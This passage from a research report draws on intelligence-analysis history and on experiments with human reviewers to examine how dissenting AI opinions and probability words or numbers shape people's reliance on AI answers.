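How others described the dissent may have mattered as much as where it appeared. The CIA kept telling senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but it added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". Officials therefore heard about the dissent from an agency that opposed it and gave them a reason to dismiss it. An AI service would run the same risk if it let its main model summarise the objections to its own answer.

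### What the inquiries concluded

The Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that conclusions in the estimate were "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

The committee's account of the African uranium claim shows how a dissent can identify the right problem without anyone following it up. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, INR analysts believed as early as October 2002 that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were probably not authentic. The committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining the documents until well after they became available. In March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that they were forgeries, and the CIA agreed four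 days later. Like clause 14, this was a specific objection that someone could have checked. But the agencies hadn't relied much on the uranium claim to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its program, so checking it earlier probably wouldn't have changed that conclusion.

The WMD Commission's 2005 report called the estimate part of "a major intelligence failure". It blamed poor collection and analysis, and faulted analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the agencies' assessments. Analysts had started from the reasonable assumption that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons, and over time they came to demand proof that it didn't. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took this as a sign of deception.

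The Army's specialists in conventional weapons wrongly judged that the tubes were poor choices for rocket bodies, which made CIA analysts more confident that they were for centrifuges. Some important doubts also never reached the people who needed them. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from a source code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him emerged after the estimate, but nobody passed them to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from a speech to the United Nations.

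Better presentation of the dissents would have fixed only part of the problem. The majority also needed to recheck its own evidence in response to INR's objections, and some of its worst errors drew no recorded objection.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

After Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small, permanent devil's advocate office to argue against prevailing assessments. The office still existed when the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 also took Israel by surprise.

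The attack shows that having such an office doesn't guarantee that a country will see a threat and act on it. But the surprise alone doesn't show what failed. Israel needed a more independent advocate if the office shared the prevailing view of Hamas, or commanders who took objections more seriously if the office objected and nobody acted. Like an AI critic that always objects, a standing devil's advocate objects whether or not the prevailing view is wrong, so commanders would have had to judge each objection on its merits.

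### Dissents that nobody counted

Famous cases make dissenters look more reliable than they are. People remember INR's dissent because the majority was disastrously wrong. When a dissenter is wrong, there is usually no inquiry and no reason to remember the dissent. Nobody has checked every dissent in intelligence estimates and counted how many were right. *Minority Sentinel* did this for language models and found that most dissents were wrong.

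US intelligence on Iraq shows why one successful dissent proves little. According to the WMD Commission, US agencies judged in November 1990 that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts hadn't detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer. In 2002, INR argued similarly that it hadn't seen persuasive evidence of a coherent effort. By then, analysts at other agencies were worried about being surprised again. INR's view turned out to be close to the truth, but similar reasoning had failed in 1990, so a policymaker could reasonably have hesitated to trust it.

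The cases also can't show what would have happened if INR's doubts about African uranium had been on the first page in October 2002, or if there had been no devil's advocate office in October 2023. They show how dissent can fail to influence a decision, but the experiments are better evidence of its effects.

### What to expect from AI review screens

If people reviewing AI output behave like the participants in these experiments, they should make more corrective overrides when an objection comes from a model that reached a different answer independently than when it comes from a model told to object. This should hold even for identically worded objections, as long as the screen shows which kind each one is. An objection should also work better when its reasons are attached, and when it appears beside the approve button instead of in a note at the end. In the lawyer's case, the screen might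 show next to the answer that another model, working separately, answered no because the notice date in clause 14 has passed.

The prediction about sincerity has experimental support, while the one about placement rests mostly on the Iraq case, where even a prominent dissent didn't prevail. Neither body of evidence shows how often dissent makes people abandon right answers. The best guess is that d′ will rise when reviewers can check the objection, as the lawyer can by reading the clause. When they can't, a sincere objection may persuade them more than an assigned one whether or not it is correct, and they could reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

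## Probability words and numbers in intelligence reports

An objection shows a reviewer where an answer may be wrong, but the reviewer also needs to know how likely the error is. Intelligence analysts have usually expressed likelihood in words. Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, found that colleagues who agreed on the words could mean very different likelihoods by them.

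In March 1951, an intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent a few days later what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the planning staff, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

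Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the meanings of probability phrases with a chart. They began by giving each of 11 phrases a number, but decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and kept only five levels of probability. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant about 75%, and "probably not" meant about 30%. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out phrases such as "serious possibility".

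Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", argued that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up hope of printing it in the back of every estimate. He also conceded that the poets were right on one important point, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms.

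The best-known example of a vague phrase comes from 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed an early version of the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success" and gave no odds. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the person who wrote the phrase later put the odds at three to one against success.

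A number might have helped, but the same memorandum contained other warnings. It called the plans for supplying the force "marginal at best" and said the Cuban Army could eventually overrun the beachhead without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Anyone who read those paragraphs had good reason to doubt the plan, however they interpreted "fair".

### The American and British scales

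The United States and the United Kingdom now have official probability scales. The American one comes from ODNI's directive ICD 203, and the British one from the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
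| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

US intelligence reports call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while British reports call it a "realistic possibility". The British terms have also changed. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists an earlier scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence on which "realistic possibility" covered 25% to 50%.

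Both countries also ask analysts to rate their confidence, which is separate from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and analytic confidence is how sound a basis the analyst has for judging that chance. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about an election between two candidates might also say 50%, but with very low confidence.

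Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse, since "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" sounds like a stronger forecast than "an attack is unlikely". American analysts therefore may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive already required analysts to explain the basis for their level of confidence. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low, after considering the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a short statement of what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. In either system, this statement is the closest equivalent to the note about clause 14 in the lawyer's dissent report, because it can direct the reader to something worth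 checking.

### What readers understand

An official scale doesn't help readers who never look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One said that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant.

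The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, and a third could hold the mouse over the term to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The main score was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, divided by the full span covered by the two ranges. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points out of 19, a score of 53%.

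| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

More than half of the people with a link never clicked on it, and those who did opened the table for only about two of the eight sentences. Slightly more than half of the people with the mouse-over feature reported never using it, even though the instructions had pointed it out. Neglect doesn't fully explain the low overlap, which was still only 44% among people who used the link at least once and 49% among those who used the mouse-over at least once.

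Readers also disagreed more about negative terms. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely". If the same is true of AI output, reviewers will agree more about what "likely to be right" means than about what "unlikely to be wrong" means.

Wintle and colleagues' bracket format combined words and numbers, so they couldn't tell whether the words contributed anything. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added a format with numbers alone. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants first saw NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. They then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or, in another version, die. The probability was given in words, numbers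 or both.

Mandel and Irwin scored overlap differently, as the share of the reader's range that fell inside the official one. The earlier measure gives people lower scores for being more precise than the scale. For example, a reader who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% would score 50% against an official range of 40–60%. By the new measure, average overlap was 40% for words alone, 72% for words with numbers and 75% for numbers alone. The last two figures didn't differ significantly, so adding words to the numbers didn't improve people's understanding of the probability.

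People who saw only words barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely". Their median estimate for each was about 50%, although they had seen the scale moments earlier. In this group, 37% gave a best estimate within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both formats and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Some may have used 50% to mean "I don't know". About one in ten of the words-only group gave roughly 50% as their lowest, highest and best estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people couldn't translate words into numbers at all, though they scored no worse than others on a numeracy test.

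People may have been more likely to answer 50% because the scenario's forecast was about *half* of the civilians. However, Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found something similar using a story about company shares. People translated "unlikely" as 48% on average and "likely" as 63%. Wintle and colleagues' participants gave more sensible averages of 29% and 73%. They had signed up to hear more about a research project, so they may have been more interested in the task than paid survey panels were.

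Mandel and Irwin's experiment gave people who saw numbers an easy test, since anyone who read "60% to 90%" only had to repeat something in that range. About 31% of them still gave a best estimate outside the range. Printing a number beside a word is a large improvement, but a designer still can't assume that every reviewer will take in the number.

Mandel and Irwin also removed the numbers from the scale for some people who read forecasts in words. This reduced overlap from 40% to 33% but made no significant difference to either measure based on best estimates. Defining the words in a glossary helped much less than putting the numbers in the forecast.

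### Scales based on how people use the words

An agency could define probability terms by the meanings readers already give them, instead of teaching readers official ones. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100%, fitted each of eight terms. The researchers averaged the ratings to get a curve for each term, and set the boundary between neighbouring terms where their curves crossed.

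In a test with 27 British analysts, the analysts' readings of the terms fell within the resulting scale's ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one. For most terms, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

Part of this gain may have come from making the terms less precise. The official American scale defines "almost certain" as 95–99%, but the Canadian analysts thought that "almost certainly" best fitted about 84% and "very likely" about 83%. The new scale matched readers much better at the extremes, where the American ranges are very narrow. A reader's estimate is more likely to fall within a wider range, but the term then conveys less. With only the five most common terms, the American scale did about as well as the new one. An AI service that needs to distinguish 90% from 99% should probably use numbers,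 since even professional analysts don't reliably make that distinction from words.

### Words as advice

A probability word can also sound like a recommendation. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound much less worrying than the writer intends.

Collins and Mandel tested the idea with an imaginary financial adviser. The adviser told some participants that a company's shares were "unlikely" to rise substantially, and told others that the shares had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in a second experiment). The remaining participants got a favourable forecast, either "likely" or a 70% or 75% chance. Everyone imagined acting on the forecast, learned what happened to the shares, and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness, and share of the credit or blame.

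When the shares rose despite an unfavourable forecast, advisers who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". The difference was large in both experiments (d = 0.96 with 258 people and 0.80 with 601). When the shares fell after an unfavourable forecast, the advisers who had said "unlikely" had more credibility (d = 0.80 and 0.46). For favourable forecasts, it made no difference whether advisers used words or numbers.

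The likely reason is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 25% chance" could sound like a reason for pessimism or hope. In the second experiment, people rated the words as clearer about what to do than about the probability, and the numbers the other way round. Credibility depended mainly on whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for that, credibility was almost unrelated to how close the stated probability was to the outcome.

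This matters for dissent reports because a reviewer is supposed to weigh the AI's doubts, not obey them. A lawyer who reads that an answer is "unlikely to be right" may take it as an instruction to reject the answer, and may lose trust in the service if the answer turns out to be right. A lawyer who reads "25%" still has to decide whether to take the risk. But the experiments involved a single forecast about an imaginary investment, and a lawyer who sees hundreds of outputs could learn from experience how much to trust either format.

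### What readers decide

Intelligence agencies have long worried that numerical probabilities would make guesses look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser drew testable predictions from this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). If numbers create an illusion of rigour, decision makers who see them should be more willing to support a proposed action, or less interested in gathering information first. Numbers might also add weight to the analyst's judgment, whether it favours the action or counts against it.

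In survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online, decision makers who saw probabilities as numbers rather than words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. These results contradicted the worry that numbers would encourage risky action.

A general reluctance to act would leave d′ unchanged, though, so more caution doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The greater interest in gathering information is more promising, because a reviewer who checks a doubtful answer can find out whether it is wrong.

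Numbers, however, made people who had to make the estimates themselves even more overconfident, especially those who performed poorly. In an AI service, the model makes the estimate and the reviewer decides what to do with it. The experiments therefore suggest that numbers could make reviewers more careful, provided that the model isn't overconfident.

A single probability also leaves out things that decision makers reasonably care about. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much new information might change it.

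A case from 2007 illustrates why a high probability may not be enough without evidence that a decision-maker can point to. CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. Analysts were virtually certain that it was part of a weapons program, but Hayden reported low confidence because they had found no other parts of one. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that such an assessment couldn't justify a pre-emptive strike, and declined to order one.

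In an experiment with officials recruited through the National War College, each of the three parts separately influenced how the officials judged high-stakes decisions. In another experiment, inexperienced people recruited online could consistently tell the three apart when making their own political forecasts. People can evidently handle more than one kind of uncertainty, though they may not use the distinctions well.

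Disagreement among models shows a reviewer roughly the range of reasonable opinion, so it is more like a confidence rating than a probability. But a reviewer with limited time may benefit most from knowing how much new information could change the estimate. Suppose a lawyer has two answers, each with a 70% chance of being right. Reading one clause would settle the first, while the second depends on how a court will interpret an ambiguous phrase. The lawyer should check the first answer, but can't tell that from the probabilities because they are identical.

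### Whether fine grades carry information

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether distinctions as fine as a 70% versus a 75% chance are informative or only add clutter. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world events to coarser scales, including the one in ICD 203, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss didn't depend on forecasts near 0% or 100%, or on questions about the near future.

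The reason is easy to see with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a service says that an answer has probability *q* of being right, and such answers are right with frequency *p*, then

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the penalty for the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect estimate, and the second is the extra penalty for stating the wrong probability. Suppose a well-calibrated service gives an answer a 78% chance, but the screen shows only "likely", which a reader takes to mean 67.5%, the middle of the American range. The extra penalty then rises from zero to 0.011.

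The result changes if the service is overconfident. If the answers it marks as 78% are right only 62% of the time, the exact number carries an extra penalty of 0.026, while "likely" carries one of only 0.003 because it happens to move the estimate closer to the true rate. The word can also move the estimate further away. If the service marks answers as 57% and they are right 52% of the time, replacing the number with "likely" raises the extra penalty from about 0.003 to 0.024. Correcting the numbers against the service's past record is therefore a better remedy for overconfidence than replacing them with words.

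Precision also matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, a lawyer who can't check the answers should reject any with less than a 75% chance of being right. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so the lawyer can't tell from that word whether an answer meets the threshold.

How much precision is worth reporting depends on the source of the estimate. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, more than either official scale has. However, those forecasters were in a tournament, where they answered questions with clear outcomes and received scores. Most analysts don't work under those conditions.

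In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts against what happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, which the researchers could largely correct by adjusting the numbers. According to Ho and colleagues, only 29.5% of the forecasts implied certainty (a probability of 0% or 100%).

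*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found the opposite fault, overconfidence, in most of them. Two minutes of training improved their judgments. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Canadian analysts were making considered forecasts in their own field for official reports, while the officials were answering survey questions. They do show that experience in national security doesn't by itself make someone's probabilities trustworthy. A user has to check the record of each source, including each AI model, since some models are much better calibrated than others.

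### The case for words

Words are easier to produce than numbers, and most people who state probabilities prefer them. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets from the US National Weather Service, where 99.9% of the probabilistic forecasts used words. Recipients tend to prefer numbers. The sender's preference shouldn't matter much in an AI service, because a model can produce a number as easily as a word. But reviewers who explain their decisions to clients or colleagues may still want words.

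The British government's official reason for using words is that most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so numbers would make them look too precise. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to the CIA, but Friedman and colleagues quote a 2015 memorandum in which the agency rules out using percentages to express likelihood.

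In Friedman and colleagues' experiments, numbers made estimators more overconfident but made readers more cautious. The fear of false precision therefore has some basis for estimators, but less for readers. A writer can also express a vague judgment honestly in numbers, such as "roughly 70%" or "between 50% and 80%".

Wintle and colleagues describe how Alan Barnes, a manager in a Canadian intelligence unit, encouraged its analysts from 2004 to 2011 to put a score out of ten after each probability term, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts objected at first that this would look like a scientific measurement. Barnes reported that they got used to the numbers, and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments. Because he was describing a practice he had promoted, his account is better evidence that the practice was workable than that it improved the analysis.

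Readers can also misinterpret numbers, taking "70%" to mean at least, at most or about 70%. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error around that particular judgment. They recommend dropping the word, so that a range can show how uncertain the specific estimate is. A service could also avoid this confusion by putting a single number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70%)".

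The advice implied by a probability word is sometimes useful. Someone facing a tornado may need to know whether to take shelter more than the exact chance of being hit. A reviewer usually has more time and must decide independently, so implied advice is harder to justify on a review screen.

### Uncertainty on AI review screens

If reviewers resemble the people in these experiments, many won't open a glossary of an AI service's probability words, and those who do will still disagree about what "likely" means. Numbers beside the words should bring reviewers' understanding much closer to what the service intends. The numbers should appear in the answer itself, not behind a link or a mouse-over.

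Reviewers who understand a report better won't necessarily make better decisions, because numbers may make them more cautious without raising d′. Finer grades should help only if the service is well calibrated or someone has corrected its numbers. If the service is as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol, the lawyer could understand a number perfectly and still be misled.

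## Experiments that show people disagreement between AI advisers

Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments in which people make a decision after seeing AI advisers disagree. These experiments come closer to testing a dissent report than anything in intelligence work. In some, disagreement made people follow the AI less, and in others, agreement made people follow it more. There is much less evidence that either helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and most of that evidence comes from situations where people could check something or learn from results.

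### Second opinions on every case

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Each review appeared with an AI model's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, most participants also saw the answer of another worker who had judged the review without AI. The researchers picked these other workers from a pilot group so that some agreed with the AI about 77% of the time, some 50% and some 30%.

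Every kind of second opinion made people accept fewer wrong answers (overreliance fell by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations) and reject more right ones (underreliance rose by 0.14 to 0.22). The changes were largest where the workers disagreed with the AI most often. Accuracy did not change significantly.

With the workers who usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the accuracy formula gives a net effect of 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6, a loss of 1.5 points. The same shifts would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

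Lu and colleagues also estimated how a disagreement affected decisions on individual reviews. Their estimates imply that a typical participant with no second opinion accepted 87% of the AI's right answers and 79% of its wrong ones. When a worker who usually agreed with the AI disputed the answer, those figures fell to 67% and 55%. People became warier of the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, with d′ at about 0.3 in both cases.

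One reason is that the second opinions weren't very good. The workers who usually agreed with the AI disputed 40% of its wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. This made them about 2.3 times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, but a disputed answer was still more likely to be right than wrong. The other two sets of workers disputed right and wrong answers almost equally often. The workers who disagreed with the AI most were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

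The median participant also finished all 20 reviews in 176 seconds. That is about nine seconds per review, far too little time to read 280 to 300 words. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who skim than about those who work through a disagreement.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model. The opinions were the same human judgments as before, and the label made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and overreliance fell in three of them. In two of the four, accuracy was significantly lower than in the control group. A real second model might have disagreed on different reviews. The experiment also didn't compare sincere objectors with assigned ones, a distinction that mattered in human groups.

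### Second opinions on request

Lu and colleagues suspected that underreliance rose because some second opinions disputed the AI's correct answers. In a third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they pressed a button. Only 34% pressed it at least once when the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and 39% did when the workers usually disagreed. Across all participants, underreliance still rose, and neither overreliance nor accuracy changed significantly.

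The results were better for the 31 people who did ask for opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone in the control group who had a similar age, education and other characteristics. The people who asked accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance was not significantly higher. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that both groups rejected about a fifth of the right answers. The people who asked were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what a dissent report is meant to help people do, with a d′ of about 0.9 compared with 0.5.

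Still, this is weak evidence because the comparison was exploratory and small, and people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful than others of the same age and education. The 44 people who asked for opinions from the workers who usually disagreed also accepted fewer wrong answers than their matches, but rejected more right ones.

Lu and colleagues suggest that asking for opinions helps because people ask more often when the AI is wrong. But the 31 people asked for opinions on 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 47% of its right ones, a difference that seems too small to explain much. Perhaps people pay more attention to an opinion they have asked for, and these 31 were asking the only workers whose opinions carried much information.

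If reviewers behave like these participants, most of them would also miss a dissent report that appears only on request. Readers of intelligence reports were similarly reluctant to click on a link to a table of probability terms.

### Whether dissenting explanations raised underreliance

The other early experiment, in *Dissenting Explanations*, seems more encouraging at first. Its 178 participants judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was right on 12 of them. One group saw only the model's predictions. A second group also saw highlighted words that supported each prediction. A third group saw all of this plus a second model's opposite prediction, with its own highlighted words. The last group saw one model's prediction with the words for and against it.

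People who saw the second model accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw one explanation. They also accepted fewer than people who saw words for and against from a single model, so having more to look at doesn't fully explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers took this as a sign that people hadn't just become more likely to reject predictions in general, because rejecting more right predictions would have lowered accuracy.

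But accuracy can stay the same even if underreliance rises:

change in accuracy = (8 × fall in acceptance of wrong predictions − 12 × fall in acceptance of right ones) / 20

If people's acceptance of wrong predictions falls by 15 percentage points and their acceptance of right ones falls by 10, their accuracy stays the same. This holds whenever the second fall is two-thirds as large as the first.

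In *Dissenting Explanations*, dissent probably made people less likely to accept the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. The researchers later had 45 people judge the same reviews without AI, and measured how closely their answers matched the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.115 without AI and 0.34 with one explanation. With dissent, it fell back to about the level without AI. If accuracy was equal with and without dissent, and people would have matched the model half the time by chance, dissent lowered acceptance by about 14 points for wrong predictions and 9 points for right ones. According to the paper's appendix, people who saw no dissent agreed more with the model whether it was right or wrong.

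So the second model mostly cancelled the first one's influence. This could hardly have changed accuracy, because people working alone were right 61% of the time and the model was right on 60% of these reviews. People also couldn't use disagreement to tell which predictions were wrong, because the researchers had used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. The experiment shows that dissent can reduce an AI's influence on people, but not that people used the dissent to find errors.

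### Conformity to panels of AIs

With more than two advisers, people can see how many are on each side. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and was right on exactly 35 of 50 cases. Depending on their group, people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered alone, saw each AI's answer with a short explanation, and answered again.

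People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the tasks. Mean accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's or the panel majority's. Each cell gives the averages for the income, reoffending and dating tasks, in that order.

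| Advice | Switched when the AI or majority was right | Kept own answer when the AI or majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 59%, 36%, 42% | 49%, 73%, 56% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 90%, 54%, 59% | 21%, 42%, 32% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 46%, 31%, 37% | 60%, 75%, 65% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 99%, 68%, 63% | 20%, 58%, 44% |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 80%, 35%, 43% | 51%, 50%, 62% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 31%, 22%, 24% | 68%, 84%, 67% |

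When three AIs agreed on a wrong answer, most people who had started with the right one gave it up. A single dissenter made them much more likely to keep it, but also much less likely to switch when the majority was right. The dissenter changed how often people followed the panel but had no consistent effect on how well they judged it. For panels of three, d′ calculated from these averages, a measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, is always close to zero. With one dissenter, d′ is lower on the income task and slightly higher on the other two.

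It still made sense to follow a unanimous panel, because unanimous answers were usually right. If the AIs' errors were independent, three that agreed would be right 93% of the time, and five would be right 99%. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI, because opposing votes cancel out. The trees had learned from the same data and probably shared some mistakes, so the true figures for unanimous panels were presumably lower.

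People's behaviour partly fits this arithmetic. They switched to a unanimous panel's answer much more often than to a single AI's, and to a 2–1 majority's answer slightly less often than to a single AI's. But they switched to a correct 3–2 majority only about half as often as to a single AI. Their accuracy improved on every task after they saw 2–1 and 4–1 splits, but did not improve significantly on any task after 3–2 splits. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. The researchers observed the splits rather than assigning them at random, so another possible explanation is that near-even splits occurred on the hardest cases, where the majority's advice was less useful.

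Tsuchiya and Baba think people were partly counting votes and partly giving in to social pressure. Some participants described pressure, including one who felt "I had to go along" with a majority. But on average, people rated the pressure from panels at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, about the same as from a single AI. The researchers also tested 18 correlations between how often people switched and how much pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AIs were. Three were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

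Tsuchiya and Baba tested another 88 people with panels of three AIs that had faces, names and a conversational tone. These human-like features had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that people treated agreement between the AIs as information. Relying on that agreement can mislead people just as badly as social pressure when the models share the same mistake.

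People may also find it easier to resist a majority when a dissenting AI agrees with them. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who disagrees with the majority must agree with the dissenter. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would resist a wrong majority as often if the dissenter's answer also differed from theirs, or if they hadn't yet formed an answer.

### When agreement means nothing

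The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, with 240 participants, shows how people respond to agreement that is worthless as evidence. The table compares those who saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, with those who saw only the combined advice.

| Verdicts from photographs and specifications | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ |
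|---|---|---|---|
| Agree, but hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0.23 |
| Agree and visible | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0.17 |
| Disagree, but hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 0.39 |
| Disagree and visible | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.42 |

Showing people that the verdicts agreed reduced corrective overrides by a third, but it raised accuracy by 3.8 points because people were following an AI that was right more often than they were. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the display would help most when the verdicts disagreed, but it changed almost nothing in those cases.

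Written explanations didn't help people catch errors either. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of right advice, up from 69.9%, and rejected 37.7% of wrong advice, down from 40.0%, though the drop in rejections could be due to chance. Each explanation gave reasons for its own verdict, and none explained why the photographs and the specifications led to different conclusions.

The results for wrong advice rest on only 16 listings, eight where the verdicts agreed and eight where they disagreed. The researchers also didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, so some people may have missed the disagreement. Disagreement didn't indicate whether the advice was wrong, so ignoring it was right. The experiment can't show whether people would also ignore disagreement that did indicate errors.

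Disagreement had no effect here but a large one on the film reviews, which is puzzling. One possible explanation is that people count verdicts. A film review with a dissenting worker had one verdict on each side, whereas a car listing with conflicting verdicts had two to one in favour of the advice, because the combined verdict had to match the one from either the photographs or the specifications. When the photographs and specifications agreed, all three verdicts presumably favoured the advice. Counting verdicts would also fit how people responded to panels of three decision trees, but it doesn't explain why a second opinion that agreed with the AI didn't lead people to accept more of the AI's answers about film reviews.

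Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they disagree, so that agreement can't persuade anyone. A lawyer who used such a service every day might soon learn that the advisers agreed whenever no separate verdicts appeared, so the benefit could fade.

### Trivia teams that learned from results

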